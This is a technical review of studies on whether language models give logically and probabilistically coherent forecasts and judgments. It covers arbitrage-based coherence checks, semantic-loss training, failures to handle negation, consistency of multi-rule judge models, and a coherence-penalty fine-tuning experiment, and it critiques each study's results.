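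Accuracy varied so little partly because daily stock returns are nearly unpredictable. If the scaled returns followed a standard normal distribution, a forecaster who knew only that distribution would expect a Brier score of about 0.205 over these 14 events, and all fifteen models scored within about 0.011 of that. The comparison therefore mostly measures how well a model turns past returns into sensible probabilities, and is a weak test of whether it can predict particular events.

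One possible reason for the correlation is the theorem itself, since incoherence directly reduces accuracy. The arbitrage profit, d, puts bounds on the reduction. Every coherent set of forecasts differs from the model's by at least d on some event, and at least one coherent set differs by no more than d on any event. The squared distance to the nearest coherent set, summed over 14 events, is therefore between d² and 14d². Dividing by 14 gives the guaranteed improvement in the Brier score from switching to that set, which is between d²/14 and d².

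| Arbitrage profit on 14 events | Guaranteed improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | between 0.0000003 and 0.000004 |
| 0.199 | between 0.0028 and 0.040 |

For a set of forecasts with a profit of 0.002, the guaranteed gain is at most about one five-thousandth of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst models. Removing that incoherence might help more than the guaranteed minimum, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a visible difference. At a profit of 0.199, the guaranteed gain is at least 15% of that gap and could exceed the whole gap. Incoherence can therefore explain some of the poor accuracy of the least coherent models, but practically none of the differences among the most coherent ones.

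Andrews and Sarkar warn that several models had training data from after the test period. These models may have seen the outcomes, which could have improved their Brier scores. A model that had memorized every return would also be perfectly coherent, so memorization could produce part of the correlation between coherence and accuracy. But the scores are too close to 0.205 for any model to have memorized many returns.

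### The same model can be coherent or incoherent

Andrews and Sarkar then tested a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, and varied how they grouped the questions. When they put all 14 events into one query, the arbitrage profit fell almost to zero, to about the amount rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced the profit, but pairing less closely related events increased it. The model could evidently produce coherent numbers when the related questions were in the same query.

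Most irrelevant remarks raised the profit instead. The researchers added a sentence in which the imaginary user mentioned, for example, having had coffee or having a phone battery at 70%. The worst remark raised the profit about tenfold. One of the most damaging was that the user's gut feeling put the probability at 70%. This remark accompanied all 14 questions, and if it pulls every answer toward 0.7, the probabilities of an event and its complement will sum to more than 1.

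Adding a relevant news headline about the company also increased incoherence considerably, although a headline might well make a forecast more accurate. Telling the model to follow a recommended forecasting procedure, which was to count past returns in each range and then adjust by judgment, had a similar effect. Giving the model the finished counts reduced incoherence.

Random variation explains little of this. In the original set-up, 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions, but the answers to different questions still conflicted. Averaging the repetitions lowered the profit only modestly.

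Questions that link several events were harder. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of equal size in which the joint events did or did not add up to one of the single events. For example, the chance that stock A lands in a given range must equal the sum of the chances that it does so while stock B lands in each of its four ranges. The profit was 0.00097 higher when the set contained such a sum for two stocks, and 0.0021 higher when it contained one for two days. A coherence score thus depends on both the questions and how they are asked, and Andrews and Sarkar did not test whether changing either would alter their ranking of models.

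### Good calibration with inconsistent confidence

Forecasters are often judged by *calibration*. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right at every confidence level, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue that a calibrated model can still be incoherent. A model that is right 40% of the time and always reports 40% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But it would report the same confidence for a question and for an easier question contained in it, and its confidence doesn't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones.

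One experiment compared three ways to measure a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's confidence in its answers: asking it for a number, reading its internal probability that its answer is true, and measuring how often its answers agreed over 16 attempts. Sample agreement, the third method, was by far the best calibrated, with a typical error of 0.25 against 0.78 and 0.70 for the other two. It also separated correct from incorrect answers much better. But it was less consistent on two-step questions, where confidence in the full question should not exceed confidence in the second step alone once the model has been given the correct answer to the first. Sample agreement broke this rule in 31% of cases. The other two methods broke it less often, but mainly because they gave near-certainty for almost everything.

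The 31% probably overstates the incoherence, because the measure counts some coherent changes in confidence as violations. Suppose the question is where a film's director was born, and the model assigns 95% probability to a director whose birthplace it can give confidently. If it is then told that the director is someone obscure, its confidence should fall. Its confidence in the full question was higher than its confidence in the second step, but a single probability distribution can account for both. Sampling error also produces apparent violations, because an agreement rate of 0.8 over 16 attempts has a standard error of 0.1.

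Matta and colleagues also examined what happens to consistency when calibration improves. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, further training on human preferences reduced the calibration error from 0.365 to 0.325 but made the confidences for two-step questions about 15% less consistent with the product rule. Asking a smaller Llama model to reason step by step improved both, cutting the calibration error by 22% and the deviation from the product rule by 41%. The second result contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that such interventions leave structural violations unchanged. These comparisons began with only 200 questions per task, and the standard errors reported for related tests on two-step questions imply that 40 or fewer were usable, so the 15% change could be due to chance.

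### Correcting forecasts until they agree

If consistency itself produced accuracy, making a model's forecasts more consistent should improve them. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program called *ArbitrageForecaster*, which corrects the model's answers without changing its parameters. To forecast A, the program generates a related question such as "not A" and gets the model's probabilities for both. It treats these as market prices, calculates where a bettor exploiting any inconsistency would move them, and reports the resulting probability for A.

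The corrected answers can still be inconsistent. For example, a model might give 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. The program uses the first paraphrase to correct the original answer to about 0.55. If a user asks the first paraphrase instead, the program uses the second to correct the answer to about 0.65, so the two answers still differ by about 0.1. Repeating the procedure on its own output brings the answers closer together, but each additional round for negation doubles the number of forecasts, so four rounds take 16.

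Because of this cost, Paleka and colleagues tried only a few versions, all with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Correcting for negation made the forecasts much more consistent on negation, and more rounds of correction increased that consistency further. Correcting for paraphrase worked somewhat less well, and correcting for expected evidence worked least well. A version that corrected for both negation and paraphrase improved consistency on both. But accuracy did not reliably improve, and neither did consistency on checks that the program had not used.

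The lack of improvement in accuracy doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's guarantee covers only the total over a set of questions, and the program reports a single corrected answer. Averaging two estimates would still help on average if their errors were independent, so the absence of a reliable gain suggests that GPT-4o-mini made much the same mistakes about a question and its negation.

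An earlier attempt to improve consistency also failed to transfer to other checks. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by prompting, which they regarded as a simple stand-in for training. They told the model to write the opposite question first and then answer both together. The share of negation pairs whose probabilities summed to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But the share of comparable failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on a check of Bayes' rule.

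These increases amount to five more failures among 104 paraphrase sets and five more among 51 Bayes sets, so they are weak evidence of harm. With the older GPT-3.5-turbo, the same prompt improved consistency on negation and Bayes' rule but worsened it on paraphrases. A different prompt, which asked the model to restate each question in a standard form before answering, did not clearly improve even paraphrase consistency. Fluri and colleagues cautiously concluded that better results on one check do not necessarily mean better results on others.

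### Training for accuracy and measuring consistency

The opposite experiment is to make a model more accurate and see whether it becomes more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and about 52,000 questions that language models had written from news articles, such as which country would host the 2025 UN climate conference. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and how well the stated probability matched the outcome, with no term for consistency. The trained model became more accurate and better calibrated on later events, and it outperformed the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on the study's own version of the Brier score.

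Chandak and colleagues then ran the ten checks on questions that Paleka and colleagues had written about events up to 2028. Average arbitrage violations fell by 15% and frequentist violations by 4%. (The main text of the paper gives 44% and 19%, but its detailed table supports the lower figures.) The average conceals large differences:

| Check | Change in arbitrage violation | Change in frequentist violation |
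|---|---|---|
| And | −75% | −42% |
| Consequence | −67% | −39% |
| Paraphrase | −33% | −17% |
| Expected evidence | −18% | −19% |
| Conditional | −15% | −2% |
| Double conditional | −3% | +1% |
| Or | −12% | +28% |
| Negation | +46% | +37% |

Training on outcomes therefore improved consistency on many checks without targeting it. But of the two checks that best predicted accuracy across models, the conditional check improved by no more than the average and the double conditional check barely changed, even though this model became more accurate. These checks may be better for telling strong models from weak ones than for measuring how much forecasting practice improves a single model.

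The worse result on negation is harder to explain. Both measures magnify gaps near 0 and 1, so a model that only became more confident could appear less consistent. That would tend to raise the paraphrase violation too, because the negation formula is the paraphrase formula with 1 − P(not A) in place of the second wording's probability. But the paraphrase violation fell by a third. Training seems to have brought the probabilities of different wordings closer together while making the probabilities of a claim and its negation less consistent. The table compares one trained model with its starting point, and another run might give different figures for individual checks.

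### What the correlations cannot show

The positive correlations have several possible explanations. Consistency might improve accuracy, as the projection theorem guarantees to a small extent. Knowledge of the world might make forecasts consistent, since true probabilities are coherent. Or a third factor, such as model size or training quality, might improve both. For example, a larger model may know more about elections and also be better at multiplying two probabilities, even if neither skill contributes to the other.

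Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that general ability accounts for part of their result. They also correlated the forecasters' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The correlation was 0.55 for the Metaculus and Manifold questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined consistency measures correlated more strongly with Brier scores on both sets, so they seem to capture something about forecasting that the exam misses. General ability could still drive both consistency and accuracy, because MMLU measures ability imperfectly. A stronger test would compare models of equal ability that differ in consistency, or change only a model's consistency. The ArbitrageForecaster experiment is closest to the second design, and it showed no reliable gain in accuracy.

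Any of these measures may stop predicting accuracy once models are trained to optimize it, which Paleka and colleagues identify as a case of Goodhart's law. Existing models became consistent as a by-product of learning about the world, so among them consistency is a sign of knowledge. A model trained to pass the consistency checks can also do so without that knowledge. For example, the conditional rules exclude answering 0.5 to every question, but they still allow a model to be certain of a coherent but false account of the world.

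Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second model search for checks that the first is likely to fail. The first model would then find it harder to pass by learning a few patterns while remaining inconsistent elsewhere, but it could still be consistently wrong just as easily.

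## Training experiments with logical constraints

Paleka and colleagues corrected a model's forecasts without changing its parameters, but the model's consistency on other checks did not reliably improve. Training might work better, because it changes the parameters that produce every answer. Most of the experiments below use plain statements, such as "an albatross is a bird", and rules that connect them.

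### Turning a rule into a loss

The *semantic loss*, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's beliefs satisfy a rule. In *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) get those beliefs from the model's next-word probabilities. They ask the model "Is a daffodil a flower?" and use the probability it gives to the answer Yes as its probability that a daffodil is a flower.

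Let A be "a daffodil is a flower" and B be "a daffodil is mortal", with the rule that A implies B. The loss treats the statements as independent, so the probability of each combination is a product. If P(A) = 0.9 and P(B) = 0.3, the four combinations are:

| A | B | Probability | Satisfies the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | Yes |
| True | False | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | No |
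| False | True | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | Yes |
| False | False | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | Yes |

The rule holds with probability 0.27 + 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.37, and the loss is −ln 0.37, or about 0.99. For a rule that connects any number of statements with probabilities pⱼ, the formula is

L = −ln Σ ( Π pⱼ · Π (1 − pⱼ) )

The sum covers every combination that satisfies the rule. The first product covers the statements that are true in that combination, and the second covers the false ones. The number of combinations doubles with each added statement. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, avoid listing them all with a compiler that turns each rule into a compact network of sums and products. Compiling one of their rules and computing its loss takes 2.5 milliseconds.

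Raising P(B) to 0.9 reduces the loss in the example to 0.09, and lowering P(A) to 0.1 reduces it to 0.07, so a low loss doesn't show which belief was wrong. If training adjusted the log-odds of the two probabilities directly, it would at first raise B's log-odds three times as fast as it lowered A's, because the model is less sure about B. Raising B is the right correction in the daffodil example, but if A were the false belief, training would mostly give the model a second false belief consistent with the first.

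Calanzone and colleagues point out that the loss can therefore harm factual accuracy, so they add known facts to the rule. If A is known to be true, the rule is satisfied only when both statements are true, and the loss becomes −ln(0.9 × 0.3), or 1.31. Lowering P(A) now increases the loss.

With this anchor, though, the loss is −ln P(A) − ln P(B), which is the same loss ordinary supervised fine-tuning would use if someone had labelled both statements as true. Here, the rule supplies the label for B.

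### The independence assumption

Semantic loss treats statements as independent, which distorts the calculation when a rule connects them. Suppose a model gives both A and B a probability of 0.5. These probabilities are coherent with "A implies B", since A and B could be true in exactly the same cases, and the arbitrage profit is zero. The semantic loss is still 0.29, because under independence A is true and B false a quarter of the time. The loss reaches zero only if the model is certain that A is false or certain that B is true.

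The same happens with negation. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.3 is coherent, but incurs a loss of 0.54 and can reduce it by moving to 1 and 0. The semantic loss prevents a model from satisfying the negation rule by answering 0.5 to everything, but it rewards certainty even when the model has no grounds for it. This matters little for facts about daffodils, but would be a serious defect in training a forecaster. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption can bias what the model learns.

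### Earlier logic-based losses

In 2019, Tao Li and colleagues built losses from logical rules using fuzzy logic, which extends "and", "or" and "implies" to degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In one common version, "A implies B" has the value P(B) / P(A), capped at 1, so there is no penalty when P(A) is no greater than P(B), as coherence requires. Calanzone and colleagues object that fuzzy penalties depend on how the developer writes the rule. If P(A) is 0.9 and P(B) is 0.3, "A implies B" has the value 1/3, while the logically equivalent "not B implies not A" has the value 1/7. The semantic loss is the same for both. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues trained for consistent answers across paraphrases, which is a simpler relation than implication.

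*Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming* (2023) combines a semantic loss with an ordinary task loss. A language model extracts relations from a story, and a differentiable logic program deduces others, for example that Anne is Dorothy's niece. The task loss penalizes wrong deductions, and the semantic loss penalizes extracted relations that violate fixed constraints. Each loss has an adjustable weight. The constraints apply to relations the model extracts from a text, while the later experiments apply them to the model's beliefs about the world.

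### Facts about seven entities

Calanzone and colleagues call their models LoCo-LMs, for "logically consistent". They trained the models on BeliefBank, a collection of statements about animals, plants and other things, each labeled true or false. The training set has 1,072 statements about 7 entities, and the test set has 12,636 statements about 85 others. BeliefBank also has 2,224 general rules, such as "if it is a bird, it can fly", that apply to both sets. These rules produce 14,005 specific implications for the 7 training entities.

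Calanzone and colleagues started from Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained it on the rules and 796 labeled statements, withholding the labels of the other 276 training statements, which appear only as the conclusion of a rule. They compared it with a model trained on the labels alone and with ConCoRD, which uses a logic solver to make Macaw-Large's answers as consistent as possible without training it further.

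The table gives each model's factual score (F1) and consistency. F1 combines the share of the model's "true" answers that are correct with the share of true statements it labels "true". About 90% of the statements are false, so a model that always answered "false" would be right about 90% of the time but have an F1 of 0. Consistency is the share of implications the model satisfies among those whose premise it judges true.

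| Model | Labels used | F1, training entities | Consistency, training entities | F1, new entities | Consistency, new entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large | none | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ConCoRD | none | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Labels only | 796 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Labels and rules | 796 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Labels only | about 54, mixed | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
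| Labels and rules | about 54, mixed | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Labels only | about 107, mixed | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Labels and rules | about 107, mixed | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Labels only | about 804, mixed | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Labels and rules | about 804, mixed | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The "mixed" rows use random samples of all 1,072 statements, including the conclusions whose labels the other rows withhold.

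After training with the 796 labels and the rules, the model reached an F1 of 0.99 on the withheld conclusions about the training entities and 0.98 on those about new entities. Macaw-Large had already scored 0.84 and 0.90 on these. On the remaining statements about new entities, F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.79. This held-out check used new entities but kept the same general rules and wording. Calanzone and colleagues suggest that the training helped with new entities because they resemble the training ones.

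Comparing the model trained with the semantic loss to the one trained on 796 labels alone makes the semantic loss look better than it is. The labels-only model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything and had no information about the withheld conclusions. The other model had the rules, which determine the answer to a withheld conclusion whenever the premise is true. A fairer baseline would be ordinary fine-tuning on those answers, deduced in advance. The closest model in the table was trained on about 804 mixed labels without rules. It scored 0.97 on new entities, compared with 0.96 for the model trained on 796 labels with rules.

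In the mixed samples, which give both methods the same labels, the rules clearly improved factuality only with the smallest sample. On new entities, they raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.81 with about 54 labels but lowered it slightly with 107 and 804. Consistency improved with both smaller samples. The rules are therefore useful as an easy way to get labels, and less useful once a developer already has them. They are also a form of ground truth, since people compiled and checked them.

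### Training on one rule and testing others

Calanzone and colleagues then tested whether training on one kind of rule improves consistency on another. They used Llama 2 7B, a larger model from 2023, and trained one version on negation, one on implication with known facts, and one on both. The test covered new entities and all the rules, including reverse implication, which uses negated sentences (if an albatross is not a living thing, it is not an organism). Each column after the first gives consistency among the model's own answers.

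| Model | F1 | Negation | Implication | Reverse implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untrained | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 70B, untrained | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Labels only | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Negation | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Implication and facts | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| All of these | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Training on implication made the model nearly perfect on implication but removed almost all of its consistency on negation. It gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. Its F1 of 0.98 covers only affirmative statements. The model is wrong about almost every negated statement, because when it correctly labels "an albatross is a bird" as true, it almost always labels "an albatross is not a bird" as true too.

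Training on negation improved reverse implication but lowered implication from 0.45 to 0.14. Calanzone and colleagues nevertheless describe most of the effects on untrained rules as positive, partly because they also count consistency with the labelled facts, which rose somewhat. Their table shows factual accuracy falling from 0.27 to 0.22 after negation training, although they say it improved. On the checks of the model's own beliefs, the only substantial improvement on an untrained rule was in reverse implication after training on negation, and the test sentences for reverse implication all contain negations.

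The model trained on everything had the best average. Its score on reverse implication is weak evidence of transfer, because that rule follows from the negation and implication rules together. It was less accurate than the implication model on affirmative statements (0.75 against 0.98), though presumably much more accurate on negated ones. The same training raised the F1 of the newer Llama 3.1 8B from 0.45 to 0.73 and its negation consistency from 0.42 to 0.80.

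Supervised fine-tuning on the labels alone is again a weak baseline. The model failed to learn even the labels it was trained on, scoring an F1 of 0.14 on the training entities.

The averages also obscure the negation model's failure with some answer wordings. Each training batch used one of two answer formats, and the test used four: true or false, yes or no, correct or incorrect, and right or wrong. On the training entities, the negation model's consistency in these formats was 0.93, 0.70, 0.02 and 0.00. Its F1 in the last two was 0.00, so it affirmed almost no true statements. If the training formats were the first two, as these scores suggest, the model learned negation only for the answer words used in training. The model trained on all the rules scored between 0.80 and 0.94 in every format.

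Two further tests used facts from other sources. In one, Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 1,227 rules about six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 narrower categories within them. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and negation consistency from 0.26 to 0.42, but reverse implication fell from 0.84 to 0.59. In the other, they tested the BeliefBank models on chains of scientific statements, for example that melting ice changes phase and that phase changes do not change mass. The models trained on implication or on all the rules contradicted themselves less often than the original. But every statement in these chains is true, so a model that answered "true" to everything would get a perfect score.

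### Questions that contain "not"

The negation problem also affects current models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the first question correctly, they checked whether it gave the same answer to the second. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52% of these cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Across eight models, the rate ranged from 37% to 71%.

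Models repeated themselves more often when they were more confident of the original answer. Yoon and colleagues traced this to how the models process negation. The word "not" weakens the internal signals that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens those for a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". If the signals for "Madrid" are strong enough, the model still answers "Madrid". This might help explain why the implication-trained Llama ignored "not" after becoming very confident about affirmative statements, although that model judged statements true or false instead of naming an answer.

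Yoon and colleagues designed a training objective to match this explanation. The more confident the model was in its original answer, the further the objective pushes it away from that answer. They found that training with this objective reduced repetition and damaged general abilities less than standard fine-tuning did. The test questions were new, but they came from the same six benchmarks as the training questions and used the same four negative expressions, so the experiment tested only whether the effect carries over to new content.

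For a question like this, if the model's first answer is correct, giving a different answer the second time is also correct, since any other city will do. If the first answer is wrong, the second may also be wrong, as when a model names Barcelona as the capital of Spain and Madrid as a city that isn't the capital.

### Consistent preferences

Language models also act as judges that compare two responses and choose the better one. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) defines three properties that such judgments should have. *Transitivity* means that a judge that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. *Commutativity* means that the order in which the judge sees the responses does not affect its choice. *Negation invariance* means that "Which is better?" and "Which is worse?" lead to opposite choices.

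The same semantic loss formula could be applied to transitivity. If a judge prefers X to Y with probability 0.8, Y to Z with 0.7 and X to Z with 0.4, the probability of violating transitivity is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336, and the loss is −ln 0.664, or 0.41. The LoCo-LMs experiments did not test this because their rules concern facts.

A judge can satisfy all three properties without assessing quality. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer response is transitive, ignores the order of the responses, and reverses its choice when asked which is worse. This is why the permutation-aware method for training judges, which enforces only commutativity, also rewards each correct verdict.

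### Judges that apply many rules

In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) trained a judge model to satisfy a different logical relation. The judge answers yes, no or unsure when asked whether a chatbot's reply violates a set of 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. If violating any one rule violates the set, the verdict on the set should be yes whenever the verdict on any rule is yes. If no rule gets a yes but at least one gets an unsure, the verdict on the set should be unsure.

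Six judge models violated this condition in about 40% to 80% of cases, almost always by being more lenient when given all the rules together. In one case, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the chatbot suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57. When the models had to list a verdict for every rule and then judge the whole set in the same response, the two almost always agreed, so the inconsistency was not simply a failure to combine verdicts. The listed verdicts themselves differed from those the models gave when shown each rule separately.

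Liao and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning on consistent responses. These were hard to produce because the models are so rarely consistent, and the trained models generalized poorly to new conversations. They then used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. Before training, they asked the model about each rule separately, twice per conversation, and stored the answers. The reward for a verdict on the whole set of rules is the estimated probability that it matches a verdict built from the stored answers.

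Suppose the two stored answers for three rules are "yes, no" for the first, "no, no" for the second and "no, unsure" for the third. The probability that no rule gets a yes is 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, and the probability that all three get a no is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. The reward is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for a verdict of yes, 0.25 for a no, and the remaining 0.25 for an unsure.

Gemma often produced badly formatted lists, so a response earns another 0.1 if it gives exactly one verdict on each rule. A complete list earns a further 0.3 if the verdict on the whole set follows from the individual verdicts. An empty or otherwise invalid response earns nothing.

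A different safeguard protects the model's judgments on single rules, which training could change because the same parameters produce both these judgments and the verdict on the set. Liao and colleagues save the original model's responses about single rules and penalize the trained model for drifting from them. At each word fragment in a saved response, the penalty is the *KL divergence* between the two models' predictions, Σ p₀ ln(p₀ / p), where p₀ is the original model's probability for a possible next fragment and p is the trained model's. It is zero when the predictions are identical. Reinforcement learning often uses a similar penalty on the training prompts, but Liao and colleagues turned that off, which allowed the verdicts on the whole set to change.

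On 500 new conversations with the same 57 rules, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of the model's verdicts on the whole set of rules but only 3.7% of its judgments on single rules, and the model still used all three answers. Its reasoning grew from an average of 1,600 word fragments to 2,200. Prompting alone did much less for the original Gemma. Encouraging it to go through every rule lowered inconsistency from 72.0% to 66.3%, but requiring it to write out a verdict on each rule left the rate at 72.0%. This again tests new content, and the study does not test the trained judge on a different set of rules.

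The same training gave a worse result with Qwen3-8B, a smaller model. Its inconsistency fell substantially, but it came to answer yes to almost every question about the whole set. Training changed 81.6% of its answers to those questions but barely changed the verdicts derived from its separate judgments.

The reward makes this outcome easy to reach, because a single yes among 57 judgments makes yes the rewarded answer. If a judge wrongly found a violation of each rule 5% of the time, independently, it would raise at least one false alarm in 95% of conversations that broke no rule. Liao and colleagues found that taking the most typical of five repeated answers barely changed the measured inconsistency, so random variation is not the main cause. A judge that is consistently too strict about single rules would produce the same effect. Some of the largest differences in leniency were for style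 rules, such as "Be creative" and "Be warm". A judge that sees one of these rules alone may apply it to conversations where it hardly matters.

The study cannot show whether training made Gemma more accurate, because nobody has a set of correct answers for these rules. The standard is the original model's judgments when it saw one rule at a time, and Liao and colleagues say that training in the opposite direction would be equally valid. In one conversation, a user asked for a brutal diet plan and the chatbot wrote one. Gemma considered this regulated advice when it saw only the rule about such advice, but not when it saw all 57 rules. The reward favours the first, stricter reading. Training in the opposite direction would produce an equally consistent judge that accepted the diet plan.

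## Training experiments with probability constraints

The semantic loss pushes coherent probabilities toward certainty, but a penalty equal to the arbitrage profit does not, because coherent probabilities allow no such profit. In a preprint from September 2026, Dragonevskiy trained language models with such a penalty and tested whether it affected other constraints and factual accuracy. This is the most direct test of coherence training so far, but it has a single author and used models with only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. He calls the experiments preregistered because he wrote down the criteria for success before each one, but he kept the dated files himself, so outsiders cannot verify the dates.

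### A measurement that met its own stopping rule

Dragonevskiy first checked whether small models were incoherent enough for training to be worthwhile. He gave four of them 600 groups of related claims, some about real capitals, mountains and rivers, and others about invented things. The main groups tested negation, paraphrase, conjunction and transitivity. He planned to end the project if the median arbitrage profit within a single question format was below 0.05 for every model. The medians ranged from 0.000 to 0.024, so the stopping rule applied.

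He accepted that verdict for the measure he had chosen, then looked at the data again. A model that answers Yes to everything passes most of these checks. It gives both wordings of a claim the same probability, affirms "A and B" along with A and B, and never violates transitivity. It fails only the negation check. On that check, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model, had a median profit of 0.472 out of a maximum of 0.5 with Russian yes-or-no questions, so it typically gave a claim and its negation the same answer with near certainty.

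The models' probabilities also changed with the format of the question. A bettor could guarantee an average profit of 0.151 per unit staked against the 1.5B model, and 0.064 against Qwen2.5-7B, by trading on the same claim in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. The 7B model was almost perfectly coherent about capitals and which of two people is older, but the bettor's median profit against it was above 0.4 on mountain heights and river lengths. The two formats differ in both language and answer words, so the comparison does not show which matters more.

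Dragonevskiy chose negation and the cross-format comparison as training targets after seeing these results. He wrote new criteria before he began training, so only the choice of targets was exploratory, not the tests of training. The measurements are fragile because he reads each probability from the model's prediction for the first word fragment of its answer. He discarded his first run because one answer option began with the same fragment as the Russian word for "true", which inverted the model's answers.

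### The loss

The full version of the loss is

L = L_task + λ · (average profit) + μ · (average of (p − t)²)

L_task is an ordinary loss that trains the model to answer yes-or-no questions about known facts. For a claim and its negation, the profit is |p(A) + p(not A) − 1| / 2, as before. For one claim in two formats, the profit is |p₁(A) − p₂(A)| / 2, where p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities in each format.

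The last term is the anchor, which Dragonevskiy added only in later runs. It is the Brier score on the claims in these bets, where the target t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The target for the claim's negation is 1 − t. Claims about invented things have no anchor, because the honest probability for them is about 0.5.

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to a true claim and 0.4 to its negation. The profit is already zero, so the penalty has no further effect, but the anchor can still lower the loss by moving the probabilities to 1 and 0.

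### Training without the anchor

Dragonevskiy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B for 1,000 steps with either the task loss alone or the task loss plus the penalty (λ = 1), using four random seeds for each. On claims not used in training, the median negation profit was 0.237 before fine-tuning. It fell to 0.003 with the penalty and rose to 0.331 with the task loss alone.

Two of the four runs with the penalty collapsed to chance accuracy on questions that require the model to combine several comparisons given in the prompt. The best run reached an accuracy of 0.975 on these questions, about the same as models without the penalty. Whether training with this loss produced a useful model therefore depended on the random seed.

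The runs also failed two of the criteria. Average accuracy on new facts was 0.789 with the penalty and 0.862 without it. The cross-format profit fell by more than half on average, but it varied too much between runs to meet the standard Dragonevskiy set.

The task loss already used correct answers, but it did not prevent collapse. It applied to a separate set of factual questions, and nothing tied the probabilities in the negation and cross-format pairs to the truth.

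### Training with the anchor

In the next experiment, Dragonevskiy added the anchor with μ = 0.5, reduced λ to 0.3, and trained ten models. He also trained ten control models on the facts alone. Every 200 steps he tested each model on separate validation questions and kept the version with the best combination of accuracy and coherence.

The table gives averages over the runs. It includes models he trained later with the anchor but without the penalty. The "facts only" figures come from the ten new control models.

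| Measure | Untrained | Facts only | Facts and penalty (4 runs) | Facts and anchor | Facts, penalty and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation profit, median | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Cross-format profit, mean | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
| Transitivity profit, mean | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.006 | not reported | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 0.553 | 0.832 | 0.789 | not reported | 0.848 |
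| Accuracy on chained questions | 0.730 | 0.940 | 0.704 | not reported | 0.914 |

With the anchor, the models met every criterion. Eight of the ten runs were stable, exactly the number required. Of the remaining two, one clearly got worse and the other scored 0.840 on chained questions, just below the required 0.85. Four further runs with the anchor and the original λ of 1 averaged 0.951 on chained questions, so the lower λ was not what prevented the collapse.

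The models with the penalty and the anchor were slightly more accurate on facts than the control models (0.848 against 0.832). The difference is about half the typical variation between runs of the same kind, so it could easily be due to chance. The anchor also gave these models more correct answers to learn from. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty need not reduce accuracy, but not that coherence increases it.

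### How much of the effect comes from the penalty

Comparing the models with and without the penalty separates its effect from the anchor's. On negation, the anchor alone reduced the median profit from 0.282 to 0.118, a factor of 2.4. This makes sense because a model that learns to give true claims a probability of 1 and their negations 0 also learns to make each pair sum to 1. The penalty reduced the profit by another factor of about 80. Between formats, the anchor alone did not help, so all of the improvement came from the penalty.

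Dragonevskiy did not report accuracy for the models with only the anchor, so there is no way to tell whether the penalty contributed to the accuracy of the combined version.

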